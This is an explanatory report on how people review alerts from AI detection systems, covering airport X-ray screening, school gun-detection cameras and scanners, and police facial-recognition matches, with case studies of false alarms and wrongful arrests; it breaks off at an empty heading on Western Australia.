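Screeners may soon have a much smaller role at some checkpoints. In January 2026, Frankfurt Airport's operator, Fraport, and the German federal police began deploying software that automatically detects prohibited items on more than 50 CT scanners. Future Travel Experience's *Fraport deploys intelligent AI-powered technology for monitoring at aviation security checkpoints* (2026) reports that staff keep the final decision.

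Smiths Detection, which makes the scanners, also promotes "alarm-only viewing". In a&s Adria's *Inside the Transformation of Airport X-Ray Screening*, a company representative explains that operators see only flagged bags and the rest go through without manual inspection. A person would still make the final decision about flagged bags, but the software would clear all the others. The company's software now has European certification, after national approvals in the Netherlands and Germany, according to a press release in Airport Suppliers' *Smiths Detection Secures ECAC Certification for AI‑Driven Cabin Baggage Screening*.

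Whether that is safe depends on how much the software misses. If nobody had looked at the unflagged bags in the 2025 experiment, at most 75% of bombs would have been detected, compared with at least 90% when people looked at every bag. To match that, the software would have to detect about 90% of bombs by itself. But threats would be more common among the bags that people did see, and Wolfe's results suggest that this would help people notice them.

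People may add less as software improves. Zhou (2026), in *Human–AI Collaboration in Automated X-Ray Screening*, had 18 students look for weapons in simulated subway baggage, with software that was right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time. When the software labelled each bag only "Danger" or "Safe", the students' *d′* was higher than the software's by about 70%, 41% and 11% respectively. But when the most accurate software also gave less certain labels, such as "Warning", the students' *d′* was 1.87, below the software's 2.56. With only six students at each accuracy level, a repeat of the study could easily give different results. Zhou also excluded a participant for being less accurate than the software, which makes people look slightly better than they were.

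### What the owner can explain

None of these experiments let a screener ask whose bag it was. This hardly matters for a hidden bomb, because its owner would lie and a trace test is a better check than his word. It matters more for ordinary objects that set off alarms.

Suppose software correctly finds several knives in a carry-on bag, and their owner is a chef on his way to a new job. The detection is enough to keep the knives out of the cabin, whatever his job, but an officer must still decide how to treat him. An officer who asks "Where were you going to use these?" and calls the restaurant could establish that he packed the knives in the wrong bag, and might then let him move them to his checked luggage instead of calling the police.

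A passenger's answer can affect whether a medical device is allowed on the plane. If the software flags unfamiliar equipment, the officer can ask what it does and whether the passenger needs it during the flight. Anyone could claim to need it, so she should still test it for explosives. But she should ask before taking it apart, because the passenger may know that opening it would break it.

At airports with remote screening, the person looking at the X-ray image sits in a separate office and cannot ask the passenger anything. Sending every flagged bag to be searched takes a decision away from the screener and gives it to an officer who can examine the object and question its owner.

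## Cameras that look for guns in schools

An officer can open a bag that airport software flags, but when a school's camera flags a gun, someone has to find whoever was holding it, and in the United States the person sent to look is usually an armed police officer. In late 2025, police responding to such alerts found a boy with a bag of crisps in Maryland and a boy with a clarinet in Florida. People had checked both alerts before the police arrived. The Maryland school district's reviewers saw that there was no gun, but their decision did not reach the officers who responded. The Florida boy was in military costume, and the detection company's reviewers forwarded the alert, apparently without knowing that the school was holding a dress-up day.

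### From a camera frame to a police car

Omnilert and ZeroEyes, two American companies, sell software that scans the video from a school's existing cameras. Undark's *As More Schools Turn to AI Weapons Detection, Questions Persist* describes how such systems work, in roughly these steps:

1. The software labels the objects in each frame of video, for example as a dog, a person or a possible gun. It has learned to do this from large numbers of sample pictures, including pictures of people holding guns.
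2. If an object looks enough like a gun, the software sends the picture to a reviewer.
3. The reviewer approves or rejects the alert.
4. If he approves it, the alert goes out and police can respond.

All this reportedly takes less than five seconds, which leaves the reviewer very little time to think.

ZeroEyes employs its own reviewers, who have military or police experience. Their screens stay blank until the software finds a possible gun, so nobody watches pupils all day. This also means the reviewer has not seen what happened before the picture.

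Baltimore County has two rounds of review. Omnilert's monitoring team looks at the picture first. Safety staff at the school district then validate or cancel the alert, and call the police only if they validate it. Principals and other staff also receive alerts and cancellations, but only "for awareness purposes", according to Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025).

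The software makes fewer mistakes than its reputation suggests. The district says it runs on more than 7,000 cameras, and a lawyer suing the district says it raises 12 false alarms a day. If the software checked one frame a second from each camera, it would examine about 600 million frames a day and raise a false alarm on one in 50 million. Even so, fewer than 1% of the thousands of alerts since 2023 required a call to the police, because real guns in schools are so rare. Some of the rest may have been correct detections that needed no response, such as a pistol carried by the school's police officer.

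### A cancelled alert that still brought the police

On the evening of 20 October 2025, Taki Allen, 16, was sitting outside Kenwood High School with three friends after football practice, waiting for a lift home. He had been eating a bag of Doritos.

| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 7:04 pm | Omnilert issued an alert for review. |
| 7:05–7:06 pm | Two district safety officials and a police department official who works with schools reviewed the alert and cancelled it. |
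| 7:17 pm | The principal reported the alert to the school's police officer. He called the local police station, because it was after school hours. |
| 7:23 pm | The first officer arrived, responding to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon. |

The district's reviewers took at most two minutes to correctly cancel the alert, and police arrived 17 minutes later. The official timeline places the cancellation before the police search, although CBS News' *Baltimore County students sue over AI system* places it after.

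Omnilert's own reviewers had looked at the same incident and approved the alert. A company spokesman blamed the lighting, the colours of the bag and the way Allen held it, and said the image still looks like a gun to most people. Allen, who says the police showed him the image, said, "It looked like a bag of chips." Both comments appear in The Banner's *Baltimore County school gun detection system mistook a bag of chips*. Omnilert has declined to share the image, citing its privacy policy, so outsiders cannot judge how hard the mistake was to avoid.

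In a November 2025 report, Maryland's Office of the Inspector General for Education concluded that the software had reacted to the position and angle of Allen's hand, which was near his hip or pocket, with something sticking out slightly beyond his fingers. According to The Banner, the office also worked out how the principal could have missed the cancellation. She opened the alert from a text message, followed the link to the video, paused it and enlarged the picture. The cancellation came as a separate text, which someone zooming in on a phone could easily overlook. The principal told investigators that she had tried to contact safety staff, and that she noticed the cancellation only after speaking to police who had already cleared the school grounds.

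Fifteen people had received the alert, five from the school district and ten from the police department. One police official had helped to cancel it. So the police department knew the alert had been cancelled when its officers set out, but the officers in the cars apparently did not.

Asking whether the safety office had checked the alert would have settled the matter, and there were 11 minutes to do so before the principal reported it. She says she tried. The school's police officer and whoever took his call could have asked next, but the official timeline does not record either of them doing so. Each person also passed on a more definite claim than the evidence supported. The software had found an object that resembled a gun, but patrol officers were told about a person with a weapon.

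The central safety staff, who see alerts from every school, dealt with the Kenwood alert quickly and correctly, so fatigue from false alarms probably doesn't explain what happened there. A principal sees far fewer alerts, so each one is more alarming, and she has less practice judging them. Sending her the alert before anyone at the district had reviewed it gave the least experienced recipient a chance to act on it.

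The inspector general recommended reviewing how many people get alerts, having everyone use Omnilert's app instead of text messages, and training staff and police twice a year. Investigators had heard that administrators were trained before the system went live, but they received no attendance logs to confirm it. Training helps only if people remember it under stress. Changing the message would probably help more. The link could open a picture with "CANCELLED" across it. The police could also refuse to send a car until the safety office confirmed the alert.

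Omnilert now says that a cancelled alert "must stay canceled". That goes slightly too far, because reviewers will sometimes cancel an alert about a real gun, and a principal who can see the gun should be able to reopen it. The district now tells administrators with concerns to contact its safety director directly, which allows for this.

The inspector general also looked into complaints that the software picks out Black students, and found no bias. Allen is Black, and his grandfather, Lamont Davis, still believes that race played a part. The inspector general reasoned that the software analyzes a moving object and not a person's race or sex. This rules out deliberate targeting, but even without information about race, the software can still make more mistakes about some groups than others, for example if dark objects stand out less clearly against dark skin. Neither The Banner nor WMAR-2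 News mentions a comparison of false alarm rates by race. Davis has also asked whether the principal would have alerted anyone if the boys had been white, which examining the software cannot answer.

### What the students allege

Allen and his three friends sued the school board, the county, Omnilert, the principal and several police officers on 17 November 2026. No court has ruled on their claims, and the details in this part are their allegations.

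IBTimes UK's *AI Flags Bag of Doritos as Gun* reports that, according to the complaint, the software gave the alert a confidence of 90%. That figure is better understood as a measure of how closely the picture matched what the software had learned to label as a gun than as the chance that the boy had one. If alerts with this score are like the county's alerts in general, the chance that police were needed was below 1%.

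The complaint says the district had set up the system to notify administrators and police as soon as Omnilert's team approved an alert. It also says that the principal sent a screenshot to the school's police officer, who forwarded it, and that officers were on their way at 7:21 pm. The students' lawyer, Lon Engel, told WMAR-2 News that the principal had overridden the cancellation. School officials had earlier said the principal did not know about the cancellation.

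*School's AI Surveillance System Flagged Student's Bag of Doritos as a Gun* (Simpson, 2026) recounts the complaint's version of the search. At least six police cars pulled up, and eight officers ran towards the boys, several with guns drawn. They ordered Allen to his knees, handcuffed him and searched him. According to the complaint, they asked him, "Do you have a gun?" only after the search. Other officers handcuffed and searched his friends, although CBS News reports that police searched only one of the four. An officer explained, "It's the Omnilert."

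The question came too late, and it was a poor one because a boy would say no whether or not he was armed. Officers can reasonably argue that nobody should stop to question a person who may be holding a gun, which makes it more important to ask questions earlier, when they have only a report of a gun. The complaint says that the officers had the picture of Allen and did not look at it before drawing their weapons, according to WMAR-2 News' *Students sue Baltimore County schools, police*. The police department has declined to comment on the lawsuit, but in 2025 it said its officers had acted appropriately and proportionally on the information they had.

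The friends' claim may be harder for the police to answer than Allen's. American police need reasonable suspicion, a lower standard than proof, to stop someone, and the complaint accuses the officers of holding the boys without it. Three of the four boys were not in the picture, according to Infobae's *Una IA confundió una bolsa de papas fritas con un arma* (2026), so even a correct alert would have been about Allen alone.

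Infobae also reports a claim that police had previously responded to alerts about toys, a stapler and a glue gun. If the claim is true, the district had some warning that its reviewers could pass on alerts about harmless objects. Omnilert has advertised that its software distinguishes guns from phones, hand tools and common office objects, according to The New Republic's *Cops Detained Teens at Gunpoint After AI Misidentified Bag of Chips*.

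The students want damages and a ban on the county's use of Omnilert until it improves its training and procedures. Omnilert has apologised for the fear they felt. The company says it sends anything that might be a firearm for review because missing a real gun is the worst possible outcome.

### A clarinet held like a rifle

On 9 December 2025, ZeroEyes alerted police to a man in camouflage who appeared to be pointing a rifle down a corridor at Lawton Chiles Middle School in Oviedo, Florida. The school went into lockdown. An officer searched classrooms but found no gunman and heard no disturbance. Dispatchers then told him that, on a closer look at the picture, the weapon might be a musical instrument. He went to the band room, where pupils were hiding, and found a boy with a clarinet. The Washington Post's *A school locked down after AI flagged a gun* (2025) tells the story from the police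 report.

The boy was dressed as a military character from the film *Red One* for a Christmas-themed dress-up day. He was also wearing a tactical vest, according to WKMG News 6's *Why AI, and a student with a clarinet*. He told the officer that he had not realised how he was holding the clarinet, and the police took no further action. The principal still wrote to parents about "the dangers of pretending to have a weapon on a school campus". Her letter did not mention the costume, and one mother, Kylee Ciullo, complained that the omission left people joking about a system that had done its job.

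ZeroEyes's reviewers described the boy's posture accurately, but they could not see from the picture that it was a dress-up day or that the corridor might be full of young musicians. Anyone in the school office could have told them both facts. A computer with access to the school calendar could have done so too, so this kind of context does not always require a person. Such context should not decide the matter alone, though, since an attacker could also choose a dress-up day.

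The dispatchers' closer look at the same picture seems to have mattered more than any knowledge of the school. The officer heard about their doubts before he got to the boy. Police therefore got better information at Lawton Chiles, where the company's review was wrong, than at Kenwood, where the district's review was right.

### Whether it was better to send the police

Sam Alaimo, a co-founder of ZeroEyes, denies that his company made an error in Florida. He told The Washington Post that sending police was better than not sending them, and that school and police leaders want an alert even if there is only "a fraction of a doubt". The district's superintendent also said that the system had worked as intended.

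Alaimo's argument is sound if false alarms do little harm. Suppose that sending police to a false alarm does 1 unit of harm, and that sending them promptly to a real gunman prevents 500. If *p* is the chance that the gun is real, sending them is worthwhile when 500*p* is greater than 1 − *p*, or when *p* is above about 0.2%. On these numbers, a reviewer who is 99% sure that the object is a clarinet should still send the police.

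The answer changes if armed officers might hurt someone. WSVN's *Maryland high students filed lawsuit after chips bag triggered armed police response* reports that an officer allegedly told the boys at Kenwood it would have been "a real problem" if they had run, and that Allen's mother believes staying put saved their lives. If that risk raised the average harm of a false alarm to 20 units, the chance of a real gun would have to be nearly 4%. These numbers are invented, but they suggest that how the police arrive matters as much as whether they come. An officer who hears "unconfirmed, may be an instrument" can approach differently from one who hears "suspicious person with a weapon".

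Schools also have more than two choices. Someone can ring the office or check another camera while the police are on their way, which doesn't delay them if the gun is real. The closer look in Florida worked this way, although it came only after the lockdown had begun.

Chad Marlow of the American Civil Liberties Union doubts that the first reviewer is much of a check. He told The Washington Post that people who hear that a computer has seen a gun, and that seconds may be critical, will lean towards calling it a weapon. Their employer, ZeroEyes, has reason to lean the same way, because missing a real rifle could ruin the company, while a false alarm would mostly harm pupils and police. A low threshold also produces more alerts, and Amanda Klinger of the Educator's School Safety Network warned of "alarm fatigue". Alaimo's policy may therefore be right for any single alert but make people less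 likely to respond well to the next one.

### A gun the cameras did not see

When the software misses a gun, it sends no alert, so a reviewer has no chance to correct the mistake. On 22 January 2025, a 17-year-old student at Antioch High School in Nashville fired ten shots in 17 seconds in the cafeteria. He killed a 16-year-old student, wounded another and then killed himself. Omnilert's software was running at the school but raised no alert. The company told Undark that there were cameras at the location, but that the shooter did not brandish the gun in view of any that were running gun detection. CNN, as cited by The Washington Post, reported that he was too far from the cameras for them to detect the gun.

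Omnilert has since advised schools to run detection on every suitable camera. Better coverage would help only after the gun was drawn. If the software and reviewer had needed five seconds, they would have raised the alert with 12 seconds of shooting left. An alert then might have brought ambulances sooner or locked down other parts of the building, but police could hardly have arrived in time to stop the shooter.

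Undark reports that critics of the school's security think metal detectors, which Antioch did not have, would probably have found the gun. The student also had a history of violence and threats, and the school had recently suspended him for threatening another student with a box cutter. ProPublica, an investigative news organisation, has questioned why he was allowed back. Staff could have asked about his state of mind and his access to guns before he returned, though nobody can know whether the answers would have prevented the attack. Such warning signs look clearer in hindsight than they did at the time, since most students who threaten others never shoot anyone.

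### Thousands of alerts before the first lesson

Walk-through scanners can find weapons that cameras can't see, but they also react to harmless things in bags. Baltimore's city schools, a separate system from the county's, have Evolv scanners in 27 high schools. Pupils walk through them about 14,000 times each morning, and roughly 30% of those entries set off an alert, according to CBS News' *False alarms, cost with AI weapons detection system in schools*. Nearly all the alerts are for things like laptops, cans and drink containers. The school system said the scanners had found no weapons in the previous school year and one BB gun in the current one.

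Those figures mean about 4,200 alerts every morning, or 156 at an average school. If pupils arrive over 45 minutes, that school would get an alert about every 17 seconds. Checking each one for 30 seconds would take nearly 80 minutes, so one guard could not keep up. Across the city, the checks would take 35 hours of staff time a morning, and there would be about 756,000 alerts over a school year of 180 days.

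When the scanner flags 30% of harmless bags, an alert carries little information. Even if it flagged every weapon, a weapon would be only about 3.3 times as likely as a harmless bag to set it off. The guard has good reason to expect a laptop, and after thousands of them he may check less carefully or wave people through. This alert fatigue resembles the cry-wolf effect among airport screeners, although CBS News reports no test of whether the city's guards suffer from it.

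A guard would be especially likely to miss a gun in a pupil's bag that also holds a laptop, because the laptop seems to explain the alert. Asking "Is there a laptop in your bag?" does not help, since the truthful answer is yes whether or not there is also a gun. The guard learns more by taking the laptop out and scanning the bag again, because a second alert would mean that something else in the bag is setting off the scanner.

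Fatigue can also lead a school to abandon its scanners. In April 2026, Pinellas County in Florida stopped a trial of weapon detectors at two high schools after ten days, although it had planned to continue until late May. In FOX 13's *Pinellas County high schools halt weapon detector pilot program after long lines*, students described long queues and alarms caused by laptops, scissors and metal water bottles, and said the detectors were sometimes off to keep the lines moving. One mother said pupils were leaving their school computers at home. The superintendent said he ended the trial to avoid disrupting exams. But Tampa Bay 28's *Pinellas school leaders to give update on weapons detection system* reports that the district also concluded it needed more trained staff and had to adjust the detectors' sensitivity.

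City officials in Baltimore interpret the lack of weapons found as a sign that the scanners deter pupils from bringing them. They may be right, but the result could be the same if few pupils had ever brought weapons, or if the scanners had missed some. One way to tell would be to compare how many weapons staff found by other means before and after the scanners arrived.

Scanners can miss weapons. In 2022, according to police, a student in Utica, New York, carried a hunting knife through Evolv scanners in his backpack and later attacked a classmate with it. The Federal Trade Commission, which acts against misleading advertising, highlighted the case when it accused Evolv of overstating what its scanners could detect. Under a 2024 settlement, the company had to stop making unsupported claims and let schools cancel their contracts.

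### A detector that works by Wi-Fi

In November 2026, Hempfield Area High School in Pennsylvania switched off Wi-AI, a system that looks for concealed weapons by measuring how people and objects disturb radio waves. Sensors near the entrance detect the disturbances, and software checks them for patterns associated with weapons. The system had trouble telling weapons from binders, metal water bottles and battery packs, according to TechSpot's *Pennsylvania high school disables AI weapons detector* (2026). The district had hoped for 95% accuracy, but the superintendent, Mark Holtzman, said it was "not near 95%."

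Even 95% might have disappointed him. If it meant that the system wrongly flagged 5% of harmless people, a school of 1,000 pupils would have about 50 false alarms every morning, though that is far fewer than the 300 at Baltimore's rate.

CurvePoint, which makes Wi-AI, says that Hempfield was a test site, not an operational deployment. This is a fair defence, because schools ought to find such faults in testing, before anyone relies on the alerts. CBS News' *Hempfield Area School District delays rollout of AI weapon detection system* likewise describes a delayed launch, which the district had scheduled for late September. But in a more confident press release in March, CurvePoint (2026) announced an agreement to install the system at another Pennsylvania school, Montoursville Area High School, and said that it provided "real-time threat detection". By November the company said that it did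 not currently support any operational deployments.

The Montoursville superintendent said he wanted Wi-AI because his district could never find the staff and equipment to screen everyone on arrival. Wi-AI would have solved that problem only if its alerts were rare, since someone has to check each one.

Hempfield has kept its older walk-through detectors, OpenGate. It is spending about $121,000 on more of them for five elementary schools, after what it calls two years of successful use, according to CBS News' *Hempfield Area School District to install weapon detection systems in elementary schools*. The district presumably relied on experience when it turned off its other detector and bought more of these, but it has not said how many weapons OpenGate found or how many false alarms it raised.

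### Guns that the systems did find

Weapon detectors sometimes find guns. Carder (2026), in *Can AI Technology Really Stop School Violence Before It Happens?*, cites a district whose system identified six real firearms. Police arrested a student after an Evolv scanner led to a loaded gun in his backpack. Any parent at that school would probably think the false alarms worth tolerating. ZeroEyes says it has detected more than 1,000 weapons in three years, but it told Undark that this total includes fake guns.

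Baltimore County's evidence is harder to assess. Julian Jones, the councilman who had demanded a review after Kenwood, said officials had shown him cases in which Omnilert's information "helped prevent bad outcomes", according to The Banner's *Baltimore County schools to retrain staff after AI gun-detection system flub*. Jones is a former fire chief and had criticised the system's use, which gives his view some weight, but his statement included no details of the cases.

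The number of guns found doesn't measure how many attacks were prevented, because some of those pupils may have had no plan to shoot anyone, and staff might have found some of the guns without the software. Beidi Dong, a criminologist at George Mason University, told Undark that gun detection algorithms work well from a scientific standpoint but that nobody yet knows how well they work in real schools. There is little or no direct evidence that such systems have stopped a shooting, partly because school shootings are rare. Even a good system could run for years in hundreds of schools without a chance to prevent one.

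Schools could learn more by testing their cameras with planted threats, as airports do. A staff member could carry a replica gun past the cameras on a day when the building is empty, after telling the police but not the reviewers. Repeating this with replica guns, umbrellas and clarinets would show how often the software and the reviewers together miss a gun or raise a false alarm. The drill could also include a cancelled alert, to find out how many recipients notice the cancellation.

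## Facial recognition matches and what officers do with them

A false face match can last for months, whereas a false gun alert usually ends soon after someone looks in the bag or finds the boy with the clarinet. The match lasts longer because it attaches a real person's name to a crime, and that person may live a thousand miles from anyone who could notice the mistake.

Police use face matching in two main ways. In a retrospective face search, they compare a stored image of an unknown person with a database to get candidate names. In live facial recognition, cameras compare the faces of passers-by with a list of wanted people. An officer who gets a live match can speak to the person at once, but a detective who gets a retrospective match may have only two pictures to compare.

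### What a similarity score measures

The software finds a face in a picture and turns its features into a set of numbers. It compares these with the numbers for other faces and gives each pair a similarity score. Police set a threshold, and the software ignores any score below it. Some British live systems use 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1, according to a briefing by POST, the British Parliament's science office. In a retrospective search, the software lists the most similar images. A trained operator looks through them and passes any match to the investigating officer.

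A high score means that two pictures look alike, but they may still show different people. Suppose one stranger in ten million looks enough like an offender to pass the threshold. British police can search about 19 million custody photographs, so if each showed a different person, a search would turn up about two such strangers, whether or not the offender was in the database. A bigger database is more likely to contain the offender, but searching a billion photographs would turn up about 100 such strangers, and the closest of them would probably look more like him than either of the two.

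An "85% match" does not mean an 85% chance that the person matched is the offender. If the offender's picture is not in the database, the chance is zero for everyone on the list of matches, whatever their scores.

*Summary* (2025), the British government's account of an independent test, reports that the national search software found the right person in more than 99% of searches when their picture was in the database. That figure does not cover searches for people the police have never photographed, in which any name the software returns is wrong.

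### Angela Lipps and the bank records

In April and May 2025, a woman used stolen identities to take money from banks in and around Fargo, North Dakota. Police in neighbouring West Fargo ran the photograph from a fake identity card through Clearview AI, a service that searches billions of pictures taken from the internet. The search returned a social media photograph of Angela Lipps, a grandmother in Tennessee, according to Gulf News' *Woman jailed for nearly 6 months after facial-recognition lead seeks $10 million*. Lipps says she had never been to North Dakota.

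People in the West Fargo and Fargo police departments judged the same match, and West Fargo's judgement was better. West Fargo police passed the match to Fargo police, who had asked for it. West Fargo police told MPR News (2026) that they did not have enough evidence to charge anyone over the theft in their own city. A Fargo detective looked at Lipps's social media accounts and driving licence photograph, and wrote that she appeared to match the suspect in facial features, body type, hairstyle and hair colour, according to Newswav's *Grandmother jailed for 6 months after AI error*.

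| Date in 2025 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 1 July | A judge signed a warrant for Lipps's arrest. |
| 14 July | Officers arrested her in Tennessee while she was babysitting. |
| 30 October | She entered a jail in North Dakota. |
| 12 December | Her lawyer told Fargo police that she had an alibi. |
| 19 December | Fargo police interviewed her. |
| 23 December | The prosecutor, the judge and the detective agreed to drop the charges. |
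| 24 December | She left jail. |

Most of these dates come from the police timeline in Prairie Public's *Zibolski* (2026). Reports differ on how long she spent in custody, and Biometric Update's *US woman jailed 5 months after facial recognition mismatch, lax police work* gives four, five and six months in the same article. By these dates, she was held from 14 July to 24 December, which is 163 days, or a little over five months. She spent 108 of those days in Tennessee and 55 in North Dakota.

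The face match may not account for all of the 108 days. Gulf News cites court records showing that part of her time in Tennessee also involved probation violations from earlier, unrelated conduct. Her North Dakota lawyer, Jay Greenwood, says she fought extradition, according to Fox News' *Facial recognition error wrongfully imprisons grandmother*. Fargo police say they cannot tell which of these explains the delay. If fighting extradition explains it, the match was still the cause, because without it she would not have faced extradition.

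Fargo's detectives could have caught their first mistake by calling West Fargo and asking which picture it had searched. Police chief Dave Zibolski said in March 2026 that they had "assumed wrongly" that the software had also matched pictures from the banks' security cameras, according to FOX 9's *Tennessee grandmother sues Fargo after being held in jail for 6 months*. The software had matched only the photograph on the fake card, which might not show the person carrying it. If a forger had copied Lipps's picture from the internet, the software would have matched the photograph correctly, and Lipps would have been another victim of the fraud.

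Greenwood cleared Lipps by asking where she had spent money on the days of the thefts. He requested her bank records, which showed her buying cigarettes in Tennessee while the thief was in Fargo. The records cannot prove that Lipps held the card herself, but the prosecutor and the judge found them persuasive. Police could have sought them before asking for a warrant. They had a fair reason not to begin by phoning her, since a call might have warned a suspected fraudster, but a bank can produce records without first telling the customer about the case. The thefts were over by the end of May, so a few more days of checking in June would have done little harm to the investigation.

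Zibolski defended the later delay by saying Fargo police did not know Lipps was in the local jail until 5 December and then needed her lawyer's consent to interview her. But *Police used AI facial recognition to arrest a Tennessee woman* (Sottile, 2026) reports that her lawyers said they had seen a 14 July email notifying North Dakota officers of the arrest. According to A&E, Lipps has said she was released after talking to a detective for five minutes. Her lawyer had raised the alibi a week earlier, so the records probably mattered more than anything she said to the detective.

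Lipps sued the city and the detective, Lucas Heck, for $10 million in September 2026. Her complaint says she has a neck tattoo and the woman in the security footage does not, as Attack of the Fanboy's *How did an AI facial recognition match land a Tennessee grandmother in* reports. If so, anyone with the footage and a clear photograph of her could have noticed the difference. In their answer, filed in November, the city and Heck deny that he failed to investigate further or presented the match as a positive identification. The city concedes that its police had no written policy on facial recognition and gave no in-house training in it, according to Biometric Update's *Police deny legal wrongdoing in arrest prompted by false facial recognition match*. No court has yet ruled on the case.

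Biometric Update's *Fargo facial recognition saga sees police admit errors* reports that Fargo has since restricted searches to its criminal investigation division, required review by state or federal facial recognition units, and promised training and monthly tracking. These rules should stop detectives from misunderstanding which picture a search used. But a state unit can also return a lookalike, so someone still has to find out where the matched person was at the time of the crime. The police have not ruled out charging Lipps again, although the interim chief concedes that the first investigation "could have been more complete".

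### Two men in Florida with alibis

In April 2025, a man in Jacksonville, Florida, bought a car from someone he had met in a supermarket car park, and later learned it was stolen. Investigators ran security footage of the seller through facial recognition software, which returned Jalil Richardson as an 85% match. Richardson lived 400 miles away in Charlotte, North Carolina, and time cards showed he was at work when the seller was in Jacksonville. He still spent 33 days in jail in North Carolina and 53 in Florida before prosecutors dropped the charges, according to Reason's *He Spent Over 80 Days in Jail After Florida Cops Arrested Him*. He says he lost his job, his house and custody of two of his children.

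Richardson's employer could have cleared him by answering one question, whether he was at work that day. A manager with no stake in the case would have been a better source than Richardson. The police could have asked before the arrest or, at the latest, in the 33 days before Florida authorities collected him.

Robert Dillon's case is worse in one respect, because he gave the police the relevant fact himself. Officers in Jacksonville Beach suspected him of trying to lure a child away from a McDonald's. CBS News' *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition*, which calls him Richard, reports that he told them he had been more than 300 miles away at the time, but they treated the face match as evidence against his alibi. The officers had no reason simply to believe him, since a guilty man might say the same, but before charging him they had good reason to ask who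 had seen him or which records would show where he had been.

The Jacksonville Sheriff's Office ran the search in Dillon's case, and Jacksonville Beach police made the arrest. Fargo police also relied on another department's search. A match's warnings can get lost when one office passes it to another, as happened with the gun alert at Kenwood. The Jacksonville sheriff, T.K. Waters, said of Dillon's case that if someone offered a face match as sufficient grounds for an arrest, he would probably throw them out of his office. His office has since said that it is wrong to assume the match decided Richardson's case. The only other investigative step Reason identifies in that case is a photo line-up.

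### Why a line-up cannot confirm a match

In a photo line-up, a witness looks at pictures of a suspect and several other people, known as fillers, and says whether any of them is the offender. The witness's answer can be useful evidence when police found the suspect some other way, such as through a fingerprint or a tip, because the witness's memory then adds information the police did not have.

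A witness's identification adds much less after a face match. The software picked the suspect because he looks like the offender, so a witness is likely to pick him for the same reason. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), which is suing on Dillon's behalf, adds that police fill the rest of the line-up with people who look like the suspect. In Richardson's line-up, his picture would then have been the only one chosen for its resemblance to the man who sold the car.

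An eyewitness identification can be much weaker evidence when an innocent suspect closely resembles the culprit. Hypothetically, if witnesses pick a guilty suspect 60% of the time and an ordinary innocent suspect 10% of the time, a positive identification would raise the chance that the police have the right man from 50% to about 86%. If the innocent suspect is a close lookalike whom witnesses pick 50% of the time, the same identification would raise the chance only to about 55%.

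A second witness doesn't help much, because the resemblance can mislead both of them. In Richardson's case, investigators showed the line-up to the witness and to his brother. A good memory doesn't protect against this either, since a witness who remembers the offender's face well may be more drawn to a lookalike. The detective in Fargo had the same problem when he compared photographs and found that Lipps resembled the suspect, because the software had already selected her for that resemblance.

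Useful confirmation of a facial recognition match has to come from evidence that doesn't depend on appearance, such as a bank record, a time card or a phone's location, because an innocent lookalike usually won't fit that evidence.

### The cases that nobody counts

By June 2026, the ACLU had identified at least 15 people, including Richardson and Dillon, whom American police had arrested since 2019 because of bad face matches. In September, Clare Garvie of the Policing Project, which studies police technology, said there were at least 16 known cases, according to Attack of the Fanboy, which cites Fox News.

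The real number is probably higher. Nate Freed-Wessler of the ACLU says that some police deliberately keep their use of AI out of their notes, so the accused may never learn that police used it to identify them. The count also leaves out people police questioned or searched but didn't arrest, and it would miss an innocent person who pleaded guilty to get out of jail.

The best-known cases may also be unusual. Lipps, Richardson and Dillon all lived hundreds of miles from the crime, and records or work could show that they were at home. A lookalike who lives two streets from the crime and spent the afternoon alone has no such proof. Police might wrongly arrest more people like this than people with alibis, and nobody would be able to tell.

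The error rate is unknown, because nobody has published how many searches American police make or how many lead to correct arrests. Fifteen known mistakes in seven years could be a small share of a large total. They are still hard to excuse, because the checks that would have prevented the three arrests required so little effort.

### What inspectors found in Britain

British police rules are meant to prevent what happened to Lipps. Results from the Police National Database count as intelligence, not evidence. An operator and an investigator must both look at the pictures, and the investigator must then find other evidence before taking action. After tests showed that the software was more likely to return wrong matches for some demographic groups, the government said in the *Summary* of December 2025 that these manual checks reduced the risk of investigating the wrong person. It also asked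 the police inspectorate, His Majesty's Inspectorate of Constabulary and Fire & Rescue Services (HMICFRS), to look into the matter.

HMICFRS reported in November 2026 that the safeguard does not always work. Its *Police forces and the National Crime Agency must improve oversight* says some less experienced investigators did not understand that they had to corroborate a possible match through further enquiries. Less experienced investigators were also more likely to request searches, according to Biometric Update's *UK police don’t know how much retrospective facial recognition helps*. In a small number of cases, officers relied too heavily on a match, "which led to inappropriate investigative action", according to the report, as quoted in LBC's *Police custody photos wrongly kept in facial recognition searches, watchdog warns*.

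A Home Office survey also found that about a third of officers wrongly thought a match meets the legal requirement for evidence of identification, or were unsure. Nearly two-thirds could not remember any training on facial recognition in the past year. The 779 people who answered were only 13% of those eligible. They may have been more interested in the subject than those who did not answer, in which case the true proportions are higher.

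Even a small share of careless cases could affect many people, because British police make more than 300,000 of these searches a year. If one search in 1,000 led an officer to act against someone without checking, that would be 300 people. This rate is hypothetical, and the police would struggle to supply a real one. Each force is supposed to audit 1% of its search records. Two forces audited the correct number and ten audited more. Seven had no auditor, two had an auditor who could not access the database, and 22 sent in an incomplete return or none.

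The inspectors also reported that in 2024 the National Physical Laboratory found the software returned more false matches for some groups than for others at the threshold police were using. The police raised the threshold, which reduced false matches but also successful ones. The National Police Chiefs' Council told chief constables about the change in November 2024. Later that month, after complaints from working officers, it lowered the threshold again.

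There is a reasonable case for a low threshold, because a search list is only a starting point and a detective who never sees the offender's name cannot investigate him. But this depends on someone checking the names properly, and inspectors found that some investigators did not. The extra risk of false matches also falls unevenly. POST reports that in 2025 tests of one system used by British police, Black women had the highest percentage of false positives, 9.9% at a threshold of 0.8. HMICFRS could not establish with certainty whether the bias had contributed to any wrongful arrest. Big Brother Watch, which campaigns against the technology's current use, lists two earlier wrongful arrests as warnings. Police held Alvi Choudhury for nine hours, and the case of a roofer in Harlesden reached court.

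HMICFRS calls these searches a valuable investigative tool when police use them appropriately, and says they have reduced the need to publish suspects' pictures in public appeals. Those appeals can also produce wrong names, from people whose ability to recognise faces nobody has tested. But forces generally could not show that the searches had improved their performance. The inspectorate's 16 recommendations include national standards, better training for investigators and clearer supervision.

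### Western Australia's nine wrong alerts

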